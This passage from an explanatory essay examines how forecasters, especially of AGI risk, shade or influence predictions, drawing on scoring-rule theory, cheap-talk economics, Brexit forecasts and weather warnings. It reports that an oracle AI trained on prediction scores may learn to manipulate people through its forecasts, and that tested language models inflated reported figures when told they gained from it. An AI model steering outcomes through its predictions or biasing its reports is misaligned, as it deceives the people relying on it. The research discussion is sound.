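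For a forecast of 0.1 to be accurate, the two countries must also believe the forecaster. If they ignore her and expect a race, the chance of a race will be 0.9 whatever she publishes, and publishing 0.1 would tell everyone else that a likely arms race is unlikely. Because she would like to prevent a race, she may too readily assume that the countries will trust her.

Both conditions are hard to meet for AGI. Governments have never faced its arrival, so their past reactions are a poor guide. They also hear from many forecasters who disagree, so a single forecaster usually has little effect. If publishing q lowered the chance of catastrophe only to 0.4 − q/100, the accurate figure would be about 0.396, almost the same as her estimate of 0.4 without any reaction. Most people who publish forecasts about AI probably have no more influence than this, so they can't use reflexivity to justify a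 very different number.

### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers study the same problem under the name performative prediction, from the 2020 paper *Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues. Engineers usually train a model on past data and retrain it when its predictions become less accurate. But if people act on those predictions, the model itself may have changed the data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if its predictions fit the outcomes that result from people acting on them.

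Retraining can reach a stable model when people's reactions are mild enough. The forecaster who publishes 0.4 in the self-defeating case could notice that the true chance has fallen to 0.2 and publish that instead. The true chance would then rise to 0.3, and further corrections would bring it to 0.25, then 0.275, and eventually near 0.27. This works because the true chance moves only half as far as the forecast does. In the intensive care case, a small change in the prediction can have a large effect, and Hudson notes that ordinary training would keep moving the prediction back and forth across the 70% threshold.

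*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of learning algorithms can achieve stability without the restrictive conditions that earlier work required. But forecasts of an AI catastrophe face a more basic obstacle. Nobody can observe whether the chance of one has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2, so forecasters can't correct their models the way a hospital can by counting deaths.

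### Why proper scoring rules stop working

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster can't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956 and that most later work also makes it.

An honest forecaster's expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the event. The penalty is largest when p is 50% and close to zero when the event is almost certain or almost impossible. A forecaster who can influence the event can therefore improve her expected score by making the event more predictable.

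In the arms race example, she expects a penalty of 0.09 whether she publishes 0.1 or 0.9, so the Brier score gives her no reason to prefer peace. If publishing a high figure made a race 95% likely instead of 90%, her expected penalty for an accurate forecast would fall to about 0.05, and she would get a better expected score by causing the race.

The score can also reward an inaccurate forecast. In the self-defeating case, her expected penalty for publishing q is

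p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p = 0.4 − q/2.

The forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is about 0.196 if she publishes the accurate figure of 0.27. It is lowest, at about 0.189, if she publishes 0.325, which reduces the true chance to about 0.24. Exaggerating worsens her score slightly, but it also makes the catastrophe less likely and so easier to predict, which improves her score by more. In the intensive care unit, the best-scoring prediction is exactly 70%, which understates the danger and leaves the patient without extra care.

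Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never exactly accurate unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. They also simulated 948 cases with five possible outcomes, using the Brier score to rate forecasts. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10.

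Changing the scoring rule only partly solves the problem. For a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design a rule under which the forecast that scores best is as close to accurate as desired, if there is a known limit on the forecaster's influence. But the rewards then become impractical, because a forecaster might get millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds and only a few cents when it is near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily high accuracy. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model where forecasters face audits.

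This problem matters for proposals to build oracle AI, a powerful AI system that only answers questions and makes predictions. If developers train such a system to get the best possible score on its predictions, it may learn to influence people through them, even though it might seem safer than a system that acts on its own.

### Making forecasters compete

One way to limit this influence is to forecast the outcome under each available option. The intensive care unit could request two forecasts of the patient's chance of dying, one with extra care and one without. Honest forecasts would be 20% and 90%, so the hospital would provide the care.

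However, a single model could improve its score with a deliberately false forecast. If it predicted that 95% of patients would die with extra care, the hospital would withhold the care. The model's expected Brier penalty would then be 0.09 for correctly predicting a 90% chance of death without extra care, instead of 0.16 for correctly predicting a 20% chance with it. The false prediction would not be scored, because no patients would receive extra care.

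Hudson proposes using at least two models and scoring each by how much more accurate it is than the others. Making the outcome more predictable no longer helps a model, because the other models' accuracy improves by the same amount. The hospital also considers only the more favourable prediction for each option. If both models predicted that 95% of patients would die with extra care, one of them could raise its score by correctly predicting 20%. The hospital would then provide the care, and that model would score much higher than the other.

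The proof assumes that every model has access to the true probabilities. The hospital also has to follow a suitable decision rule even when the models' predictions differ, which may mean ignoring one of them. And it must describe its options in enough detail. If it asks about "extra care" without saying which treatments this includes, the models may still influence which treatments it chooses.

Hudson tested the method in a simple simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Models trained without competition were best at predicting the result of the chosen action, partly because they had steered the choice towards predictable actions. Models trained to compete were more accurate across all the actions and led to better decisions. Competition also reduced manipulation by models that had already learned to manipulate.

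This is promising for AI systems that make many predictions with quick results, but it would be hard to apply to human forecasts of AGI. The forecasters disagree about basic facts, nobody will be able to score them for years, and some may care more about influencing governments than about beating their rivals.

### How people respond to predictions about themselves

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether people behave differently when they think an AI system has predicted their choice. They ran four online studies with a total of 1,305 participants, using a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory.

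In the main task, participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always contained $1. Box B contained $3 if the AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants chose before they learned the prediction, knowing that their choice couldn't change what was in the boxes. Taking both therefore always paid $1 more than taking only Box B. The AI system didn't analyse anyone's behaviour to make its supposed predictions.

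Of the 601 participants in the second study, 15.3% took only Box B when they thought a random generator had determined its contents, compared with between 42% and 45% when they thought an AI system had predicted their choice. The third study described everyday decisions with a similar structure, such as whether to attend another job interview. People gave up the guaranteed benefit in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% when an AI system had made one, and 36.6% when a human expert had, so the effect is not unique to AI.

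The fourth study tested what happened when people could see whether the predictions were right. Naito and Shirado had 201 participants make the same choice five times and told them the prediction and the result after each round. For about half the participants, the system always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the others it always predicted that they would take both.

Among the people the system always predicted would take both boxes, the share taking only Box B fell over the five rounds but was still 30.6% in the last, twice the 15.3% in the random condition of the second study. In the other group, the share stayed about the same. Across both groups, the proportion of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The system never changed its predictions, but it looked more accurate because people changed their behaviour.

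Naito and Shirado interpret this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the payoffs can explain part of it. When the system always predicted that people would take both boxes, Box B was always empty, so anyone who took only Box B earned nothing and had an obvious reason to take both next time.

The evidence that predictions still influence people after failing is also limited. The fourth study had no random condition of its own, and the 15.3% came from different people who made the choice only once. Participants also saw different numbers of failures. Someone who always took only Box B saw every prediction fail, while someone who always took both boxes saw none fail.

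The experiment is only indirect evidence about public forecasts, because its predictions concerned each person's own choice and determined how much money was in the box. A published forecast of an AI catastrophe concerns what many people and organisations will do, and its readers can see the number before they act. Still, the first three studies suggest that people may act on a prediction without any evidence that its source is reliable.

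The fourth study also shows why a good track record can mislead. If an influential forecaster predicts rapid progress in AI and investors respond by funding it, her forecast may come true partly because she published it. Her success would then be weaker evidence of how well she could predict progress in a field where her forecasts had no influence.

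## Does a biased forecast work on people who suspect it?

Exaggerating to a company that ignores the public's share of a loss works only if the company believes the forecaster. A company that suspects her of exaggerating may adjust her figure downward, and if she expects this, she may exaggerate more. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, using models in which a well-informed sender tries to influence a listener who knows the sender's goals.

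### Cheap talk

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it on receipt. Most forecasts of AGI are cheap talk, because anyone can publish one and nobody can check it for years.

The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which shows that a sender with a known bias can't convey exactly what she knows. At best, she can tell the listener which of several ranges the true value falls in.

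Suppose a forecaster knows the chance of a disaster, and her listener initially thinks every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. He wants his estimate to be as close as possible to the true chance, but she wants it to be 0.05 too high, and he knows this. If he took her figures at face value, she would say 0.35 when she believed 0.30. He would therefore subtract 0.05, so she would say 0.40, and he would have to subtract 0.10. These adjustments never end, because whatever he subtracts, she does better by adding 0.05 more than that.

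Ranges can work where exact figures can't, because moving up a whole range would raise his estimate by more than she wants. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, derives where the boundaries must lie if both sides dislike errors in proportion to their square. At each boundary, the forecaster must be indifferent between the message below it and the message above it. This makes each range wider than the one below it by four times her bias, which is 0.2 here. Three ranges fit between 0 and 1, but a fourth would not:

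| What she believes | Width of the range | What he concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.13 | 0.13 | About 0.07 |
| 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Above 0.47 | 0.53 | About 0.73 |

A forecaster who believes 0.10 would like her listener to think 0.15. She can make him think either 0.07 or 0.30, and 0.07 is closer, so she sends the low message. At the upper boundary, a forecaster who believes 0.47 would like him to think 0.52, which is halfway between 0.30 and 0.73, so she is indifferent between the middle and high messages.

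Her warnings of high risk are the vaguest. The top range is four times as wide as the bottom one, so he can't tell a risk of 50% from near certainty. If she instead wanted his estimate to be 0.05 too low, the boundaries would be near 0.53 and 0.87, and her reassurances would be the vaguest.

A larger bias leaves fewer ranges. With a bias of 0.01, there can be up to seven. A forecaster who wants the estimate to be 0.2 too high, like the one who tells the minister 30% when she believes 10%, can convey only whether the chance is above or below 10%. With a bias of 0.25 or more, a forecaster can convey no information about the chance.

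The forecaster, too, would be better off if she gave exact, honest reports and the listener believed them. His estimate would then always be 0.05 below the one she wants, a squared error of 0.0025. With three ranges, her average squared error is about 0.018, more than seven times as large. But she can't win his trust by promising to be honest, because she would make the same promise if she meant to exaggerate.

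Three ranges is also the best she can hope for. Wolitzky notes that there is always another stable outcome in which the listener ignores everything she says. She then has no reason to make her messages informative, so he is right to ignore them.

All this assumes that the forecaster wants listeners to make a higher estimate when the danger is greater. An activist who wants AI banned however small the risk would always choose the most frightening message, so a suspicious listener would learn nothing from her warnings. The same goes for the predictions of a company that wants investment however poor its prospects.

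Even these people may be able to make credible comparisons. Wolitzky gives an example, from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two products who wants the customer to buy either one. The customer has no reason to believe her if she says both are excellent. But she doesn't care which one he buys, so he can believe her when she says which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Likewise, someone who wants more spending on AI safety, but doesn't mind how governments divide it, can credibly say that cyberattacks are a greater danger than engineered viruses.

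A listener might also consult two forecasters and threaten, if their figures differ, to do something they would both hate. This can make both tell the truth if they know the same facts. But people who forecast AGI disagree sincerely, so the threat would also punish honest forecasters.

### When some listeners are credulous

In Crawford and Sobel's model, listeners are not fooled on average. That is hard to reconcile with evidence that financial analysts give overoptimistic recommendations and that some investors follow them. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) therefore adds credulous listeners, who believe what they are told.

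Suppose a forecaster is addressing a crowd and wants its average estimate to be 0.05 too high. Kartik and colleagues show that, in a simple case, she will exaggerate by her bias divided by the credulous share of the crowd. If a quarter of the crowd is credulous, that is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. When she believes 0.3, she says 0.5. The wary three quarters subtract 0.2 and get back to 0.3, while the credulous believe 0.5. The average estimate is

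0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.35,

which is exactly what she wanted. She has no reason to change her figure, and the wary have no reason to change their discount.

A biased forecast can therefore work on a suspicious public, but only by misleading the people who don't suspect it. The fewer of them there are, the more the forecaster has to exaggerate. She exaggerates by 0.1 if half the public is credulous, and by 0.5 if only a tenth is. Teaching most people to be wary would protect them but leave the others with a more distorted picture.

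The formula works only on a scale with no upper limit, such as AI's economic benefits in dollars. A probability can't go above 1, but with a quarter of the crowd credulous, someone who believed 0.9 would have to say 1.1. Kartik and colleagues note that when the scale has an upper limit, wary listeners can work out what the forecaster believes only if that belief is below a certain level. Above that level, forecasters with different beliefs make the same extreme claim.

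A forecaster advising one person can't rely on averages across readers. If she doesn't know whether a minister is wary or credulous, she exaggerates until the harm from overalarming a credulous minister balances the gain from alarming a wary one. If he is credulous, he overreacts even by her standards, perhaps by imposing a ban when she wanted a testing programme.

Lying may also harm the forecaster, for example through a legal penalty or a bad conscience. Kartik and colleagues consider a forecaster who faces such harm and whose listeners are all wary. She still exaggerates, but if the scale has no upper limit, the listeners work out exactly what she believes. She gains no influence and still suffers the harm. She can't stop exaggerating, because listeners who expect it would take an honest figure to mean something lower. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, found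 that when the scale has a top, listeners again can't tell the highest claims apart, however much lying harms the forecaster.

Credulous listeners help wary ones in one respect. In *Naive audience and communication bias* (2006), Ottaviani and Squintani found that when a listener may be naive, the forecaster exaggerates but conveys more precise information than if all listeners were strategic. In the crowd example, wary listeners work out the forecaster's exact belief instead of a range.

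That result requires wary listeners to know both the forecaster's bias and how many people are credulous. Someone listening to a forecaster of AI catastrophe knows neither. If she has added 0.2 to her forecast and he subtracts only 0.1, he still overestimates the danger, and if he subtracts 0.3, he underestimates it.

### The cost to honest forecasters

Suppose the crowd is used to forecasters who add 0.2 to their real estimates. An honest forecaster arrives, but the crowd can't tell she is different. She believes 0.3 and says so. The wary three quarters of the crowd subtract 0.2 and conclude 0.1, while the credulous quarter believe 0.3. The crowd's average estimate is 0.15, half of hers.

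The effect on decisions can be worse than the effect on beliefs. The hospital in the cyberattack example should buy protection if the chance of an attack is above 0.05. If it hears an honest forecast of 0.1 and subtracts 0.2, it will conclude that there is no danger and buy nothing.

If listeners know that half of all forecasters exaggerate but don't know which ones, they might subtract 0.1 from every figure. Suppose two forecasters both believe the right figure is 0.3. The honest one says 0.3 and listeners believe 0.2, while the exaggerator says 0.5 and listeners believe 0.4. The exaggerator gains influence and the honest forecaster loses it. Similarly, investors who have learned to halve every AI company's revenue forecast will also halve the accurate ones.

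If an honest forecaster whose estimate is 0.3 said 0.5 so that wary listeners would discount it to 0.3, she would mislead anyone who took her literally and confirm to everyone else that they were right to discount her. The record of false alarms in other fields is better evidence of how strongly real audiences react to earlier exaggeration than these models are.

### Bayesian persuasion

A forecaster can sometimes influence a fully rational listener without lying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses in advance how to investigate, reports the result honestly as the law requires, and gets the judge to convict 60% of defendants.

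The same method works for warnings. Suppose a regulator knows that 20 of every 100 new AI systems are dangerous, and restricts a system if the chance that it is dangerous is at least 50%. With no further information, it restricts none. If a testing institute told the regulator exactly which systems were dangerous, it would restrict only those 20 in every 100.

The institute would like it to restrict more. It announces that it will issue a warning for every dangerous system and for a quarter of the safe ones, chosen at random. Out of 100 systems, it issues

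20 + (80 / 4) = 40

warnings. Half of these concern dangerous systems, so a warning means a 50% chance of danger, which is just enough for the regulator to act. It restricts 40 systems instead of 20, knowing exactly how the warnings work.

The regulator gains nothing from the warnings if it regards the two kinds of error as equally bad. Without them, it would leave all 100 systems alone and be right about 80. With them, it correctly restricts 20 and correctly leaves 60 alone, so it is still right about 80. Full information would have let it treat all 100 correctly. A company seeking investment could use the same method by designing a demonstration that every good product and a quarter of the bad ones would pass.

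The rule has to be public, because the regulator must know about the false alarms to work out that a warning means a 50% chance of danger. It also has to be binding, because the institute will still want the regulator to restrict a system after learning that the system is safe. If the institute could quietly add warnings, it would end up issuing them for all 100 systems. The regulator would realise that a warning meant only a 20% chance of danger and would stop acting on them.

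The institute could bind itself by choosing an imprecise test in advance and having an auditor publish every result. If the test flags every dangerous system and a quarter of the safe ones, and the institute has no other evidence, it can honestly say that a flagged system has a 50% chance of being dangerous. Its forecasts would be calibrated but less refined than they could have been. If it knew that a system was safe and still said 50%, it would be shading.

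Hardly anyone who publishes a forecast about AGI has committed to such a rule. They decide what to say after forming an opinion, and nobody else can see how that opinion shaped what they said. Wolitzky notes that this inability to commit is the difference between cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion.

### The Brexit forecasts

These models describe what a biased forecaster would do, but they don't show that professional forecasters do it. Bizzotto, Cipullo and Reslow (2024), in *Biased Forecasts and Voting*, looked for evidence in economic forecasts made around the time of the 2016 Brexit referendum.

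The paper begins with a model of a forecaster who knows how the economy would perform under Leave and under Remain, and publishes a forecast for each. She wants Remain to win but also wants a reputation for honesty. The voter takes her forecasts at face value. Financial markets judge her honesty by comparing her forecasts with what happens, but they can check only the forecast for the option that wins.

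If Remain is the favourite, lying about Leave is safer, because there will probably never be an economy under Leave to check the forecast against. It is also more effective, because voters know less about what Leave would bring. In a numerical example, a forecaster with little at stake doesn't lie. She starts lying about Leave once her stake is large enough, but doesn't lie about Remain as well until it is about eight times that size. In another example, the forecaster still lies selectively even though the voter is fully rational and allows for the forecaster's motives.

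The model also predicts that forecasters with more influence over voters will lie more. After the vote, a forecaster who has lied will stick to her figure for a while, since changing it immediately would reveal the lie. She will drop the bias gradually as new information gives her an excuse.

To test this, Bizzotto and colleagues used a monthly Treasury survey of 44 forecasters. Some were financial institutions, which stood to lose heavily if Leave won. Their share prices fell by an average of 16% in the two days after the vote. The researchers used the other forecasters, such as research companies, as a guide to what the financial institutions would have predicted with nothing at stake.

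The two groups had made similar forecasts before the government announced the referendum, and their forecasts for Remain still matched afterwards. But in the July survey, just after Leave won, the financial institutions' forecasts of growth in 2017 were 0.73 percentage points lower than the others', after allowing for the groups' usual differences. The average forecast across both groups was 0.48%, and the economy grew by 1.9%. Three other ways of identifying forecasters with something at stake, such as looking for a large fall in their share price, gave gaps of about 0.5 points.

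Among the financial institutions, those that the media had quoted often in 2015 were another 0.42 points more pessimistic. Forecasters who often appeared in newspapers read by undecided or Leave voters also tended to be more pessimistic, but those in papers read mainly by Remain voters did not. This is evidence against the idea that forecasters were telling readers what they wanted to hear, since Remain voters would have been the most receptive to bad news about Leave. The gap between financial institutions and other forecasters then narrowed and had almost disappeared by the end of 2016.

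Bizzotto and colleagues also checked whether financial institutions always become gloomier in a crisis. They found no significant gap after the September 2001 terrorist attacks, after French voters rejected the European constitution in 2005, or after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. The financial institutions were also not generally less accurate between 1998 and 2015.

This is good evidence that forecasters with more at stake were more pessimistic about Leave, but weaker evidence that they meant to influence the vote. The Treasury survey asked each forecaster only about the most likely future, which before the referendum meant Remain. Bizzotto and colleagues had to use forecasts from early July, after the vote, to represent what each institution had been saying about Leave in June. In a separate survey, the average forecast for Leave was the same in both months, but that survey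 was anonymous, so it can't show that the gap between financial institutions and others existed before the vote.

The bankers may have been sincere. They had just watched their share prices collapse, so they may have expected the worst and become more optimistic as the economy held up. This is less likely given that there was no gap in 2008, when banks were at the centre of the crisis. But the Brexit vote, unlike that crisis and the other two events, threatened British banks' access to the European market, and bankers may have understood this threat better than other forecasters did. The extra pessimism of the often-quoted institutions is harder to explain as sincere, although they may also have been larger or more exposed to Europe. Private forecasts from June 2016 that were more optimistic than the public ones would show that the bankers had exaggerated, but the study has none.

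The 2016 Brexit referendum also can't show that biased forecasts changed many votes. Bizzotto and colleagues examined a survey of 6,115 voters from the days around 23 May, when the Treasury published a forecast that leaving the EU would reduce GDP by 3.6% to 6% within two years. Compared with their own earlier answers, voters interviewed after the forecast were about 5 percentage points more likely to say they understood the issues, and about 4 points more likely to say they were interested and would vote. These answers suggest that people noticed the forecast, but not that they believed it or moved towards Remain, and Leave won with 51.9% of the vote.

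### Forecasts about the path not taken

The Brexit model may help show where to look for shading in the AI debate, because forecasters there also predict the outcomes of two paths, only one of which will be taken.

A forecaster who exaggerates what would happen if AI were regulated, or if a system were built, is least likely to be caught when that event is unlikely, because the forecast can be checked only if the event happens. Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would require a licence to train the largest AI models, and most people expect it to fail. An opponent who believes that licensing would eliminate 50,000 jobs can say that it would eliminate a million, and if the bill fails, nobody will be able to check. Likewise, if the legislature is about to ban a new AI system, a supporter of the ban who believes the system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster can say 30%, because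 the ban would prevent anyone from testing the claim.

Predictions of harm are also less likely to be tested than predictions of benefit, because people who believe them may reject the option that would test them. If the million lost jobs persuade legislators to reject the bill, nobody will see how many jobs would have been lost. The same problem arises if the 30% persuades them to pass the ban. But if they allow the system because someone promised that it would double economic growth, everyone can see whether it does. A promise that licensing will cost nothing can also be checked if the bill passes. Listeners should therefore be especially wary of a forecaster who predicts terrible consequences from an option that she opposes and that is unlikely to be chosen.

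The Leave vote shows that an unlikely option sometimes wins, which lets people check the forecasts about it. Another country may choose the option that this one rejects, though an exaggerator could blame a wrong forecast on differences between the countries. But if the legislature allows the system and no disaster follows, the supporter of the ban can still point out that she gave that outcome a 70% chance.

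### Forecasters who want to stand out

Professional forecasters may also misreport their beliefs even if they don't care about policy. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) studies the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about 40 people predict variables such as growth, inflation and unemployment each quarter.

Gemmi and Valchev found that forecasters put too much weight on their own information and too little on information that everyone had, such as the previous survey's average forecast. Wanting to stand out would explain this, since a forecaster gains most by being right when everyone else is wrong. A general tendency to overreact to news would not, because it would affect both kinds of information. The survey is anonymous, but its members also publish forecasts under their own names, and Gemmi and Valchev found evidence that members use the same figures in both.

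The Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which it doesn't release for five years, showed no such pattern. This supports the explanation, although the Fed's staff may differ from private forecasters in other ways.

This behaviour improves the survey's average forecast. Each forecaster exaggerates whatever sets her apart, and these exaggerations largely cancel out because they point in many directions. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the average is 30% to 100% more precise than it would be if everyone reported what they believed, and that true disagreement is 20% to 80% smaller than the survey suggests. If people who forecast AGI also compete for attention, they may disagree less than their published dates imply.

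### Language models as biased advisers

People increasingly get advice from AI systems whose owners have their own interests, such as selling a product. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models behave in Sobel and Crawford's game. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were each given a number between 0 and 1 and told to send a message to a listener who would try to estimate the number. In some rounds, the instructions said that the model would do best if the estimate was too high by a stated amount, from 0.01 to 0.12. In other rounds, the model would do best if the estimate was accurate.

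The models mostly stated the true number plus their bias. When the bias was 0.01, for example, 99.5% of their figures were within 0.002 of that sum. The results were almost the same whether the instructions stressed honesty or told the models to maximise their own payoff. The listener was a statistical procedure that had learned from earlier messages how much to subtract, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. A person who took the figures literally would have been misled by the full amount of the bias.

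When Hasani Balyani and colleagues specified how many ranges to use, the more advanced models could be vague in the way the theory predicts. Gemini 3.5 Flash then gave a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages, while the four less advanced models almost never did. The models may have reproduced the formula from their training data instead of deriving it.

This doesn't show that language models are honest advisers, because vagueness would have worsened their own results against a listener that had already learned to correct for the bias. The listener could learn that correction only because it had seen hundreds of messages alongside the true numbers, and no such record exists for forecasts of AGI.

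## What happened when forecasters in other fields biased their forecasts?

Rain forecasts, unlike AGI forecasts, have a long record that anyone can check. Weather is also the field in which researchers have best measured how people react to warnings that prove wrong. The records in climate science, military intelligence and public construction are less complete, but the stakes are higher.

### Rain

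For years, when the Weather Channel, an American television network and website, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about one time in twenty. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 14 months of the website's daily forecasts with readings from nearby weather stations in 42 American cities. The Weather Channel gave a same-day chance of 20% on 4,930 occasions, and it rained on 5.5% of them.

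Forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, so most of the bias was in the low forecasts. On average, the same-day forecasts gave a 23.2% chance of rain, but it rained 18.0% of the time. The gap was 8.6 percentage points from April to September and 2.9 points in the colder months.

The main evidence that the Weather Channel biased its rain forecasts on purpose comes from Bruce Rose, one of its meteorologists and a former vice president of the company. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) reproduces part of an article by the statistician Nate Silver, who interviewed Rose. Rose told him that if the forecasts had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble." Silver's explanation is that people hardly notice when forecast rain doesn't come, but they blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. In a passage from his 2012 book, which a reader posted on Econlib (2014), Silver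 calls the bias deliberate and says the Weather Channel is willing to admit it.

Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with Rose, suggest a more innocent cause. The forecasters changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than entering probabilities themselves. A computer program then adjusted the probabilities as little as possible to fit the new description. Since any chance of precipitation up to 29% counted as dry, the program seems to have treated all the low probabilities as nearly the same.

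Silver also says that commercial forecasters avoid a 50% chance of rain because it sounds indecisive, and flip a coin to choose between 40% and 60%. The Weather Channel did avoid 50% in its forecasts for eight days ahead, giving a 60% chance 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. But Bickel and Kim report that its human forecasters rarely changed forecasts for more than six days ahead, so most of these figures came from a computer and not from forecasters flipping coins.

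Rose's remark is therefore good evidence that the company knew about the bias and had a commercial reason to keep it, but weaker evidence that anyone set out to turn 5% into 20%. Knowingly leaving a bias in place because customers prefer it is still shading, even if a computer program introduced the bias.

Neither Rose nor Silver says how many complaints the bias prevented. It probably did each viewer little harm. Suppose a viewer would pay $1 to avoid carrying an umbrella and $10 to avoid getting soaked, so that an umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 10%. A viewer who hears "20%" when the real chance is 5.5% will carry one and be 45 cents worse off, on average, than if they had left it at home. Regular viewers could also learn from experience that 20% meant "probably dry". Anyone who needed better numbers could get them free from the government's National Weather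 Service, whose forecasts Silver describes as well calibrated.

### Tornado warnings

False alarms are more serious when ignoring a warning can kill. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) attributes this largely to a lack of the technology and staff needed to detect tornadoes more accurately. But forecasters also tend to warn too readily because they consider a missed storm worse than a false alarm, as LeClerc (2014) notes in the psychology dissertation *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*.

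A forecaster who issues a tornado warning when the risk is low isn't necessarily biasing her forecast. But as with exaggerated probabilities, people may stop responding after too many warnings prove wrong. Researchers call this the false-alarm effect or cry-wolf effect.

The strongest evidence for the effect comes from deaths and injuries. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false, after allowing for factors such as the tornado's strength. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between areas), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher.

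Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms did about as much harm as longer notice did good. They concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms. This suggests that warning more often isn't always safer. However, other differences between areas with many false alarms and areas with few could explain the result, and the comparison doesn't show how individuals responded to the warnings.

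Results are less consistent in surveys that ask people what they did. Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States in 2016 and matched them with the record of tornado warnings in their counties. Neither the number of warnings nor the share that were false predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to report taking shelter or other precautions.

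Earlier surveys had conflicting results. According to Lim and colleagues, a 2015 survey by Trainor and colleagues found that a county's actual false alarm rate predicted how people responded, but not how common they thought false alarms were. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who perceived more false alarms and more missed tornadoes trusted the National Weather Service less and were less inclined to respond to future warnings. Lindell and colleagues (2016) found no significant effect on whether people expected to take shelter.

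These surveys depend on people's memories and intentions, and they can't include anyone killed by a tornado. In the 2016 survey, an average of 87% to 88% of the warnings in respondents' counties had been false, so it is weak evidence about places where warnings are usually right. False alarms probably do some harm, but the high estimates based on casualty figures may overstate that harm.

Experience with other dangers is just as mixed. In the Nautilus article *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor of Carnation says he drives to the evacuation site whenever the alarm sounds and finds that nobody has followed him. But LeClerc cites a 1991 analysis of hurricane evacuations suggesting that most people who leave home unnecessarily will leave again next time.

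### A laboratory test of false alarms

LeClerc tested the effect directly by asking students to manage a company that salts icy roads. On each of 60 simulated nights, they could pay $1,000 for salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting was therefore worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

A computerised adviser recommended salting the roads at a different threshold for each group. Half the students with an adviser saw only its recommendation and a temperature forecast, while the other half also saw the probability of freezing. The roads froze on 18 nights. LeClerc judged the students' decisions by their expected cost per night, so that luck with the weather wouldn't affect the results.

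| Adviser's threshold | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

The adviser with the 10% threshold never missed a freeze, but the students who saw only its advice did no better than a group with no adviser. Both groups' decisions cost $1,084 a night. Following even this overcautious advice every night would have cost the students about $963, but they often ignored it.

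The students with the correctly set adviser often ignored it too. Following its advice would have cost them $920 a night, but they paid $1,050. In an earlier version of the task, students followed the adviser for an average of only three nights before they stopped. The 20% threshold was right for the costs they faced, but it produced mostly false alarms, which the students seem to have taken as a sign of bad advice.

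Reducing false alarms slightly didn't solve the problem. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), the students who saw only advice didn't make significantly better decisions with a 30% threshold than with a 20% one, and were no more likely to comply. Telling students the probability worked better. With the threshold at 20%, it lowered the cost by about $59 a night and made them more likely to follow the advice. LeClerc and Joslyn considered the cry-wolf effect significant but moderate in size, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included*.

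In every group, more than half of the adviser's recommendations to salt were false alarms, so the experiment can't show how quickly a forecaster whose warnings are usually right would lose trust. The students also had no reason to think the adviser was exaggerating on purpose. People who discover a forecaster misled them may react more strongly than people who think she made an honest mistake, but neither this experiment nor the tornado studies tested that.

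### Climate change

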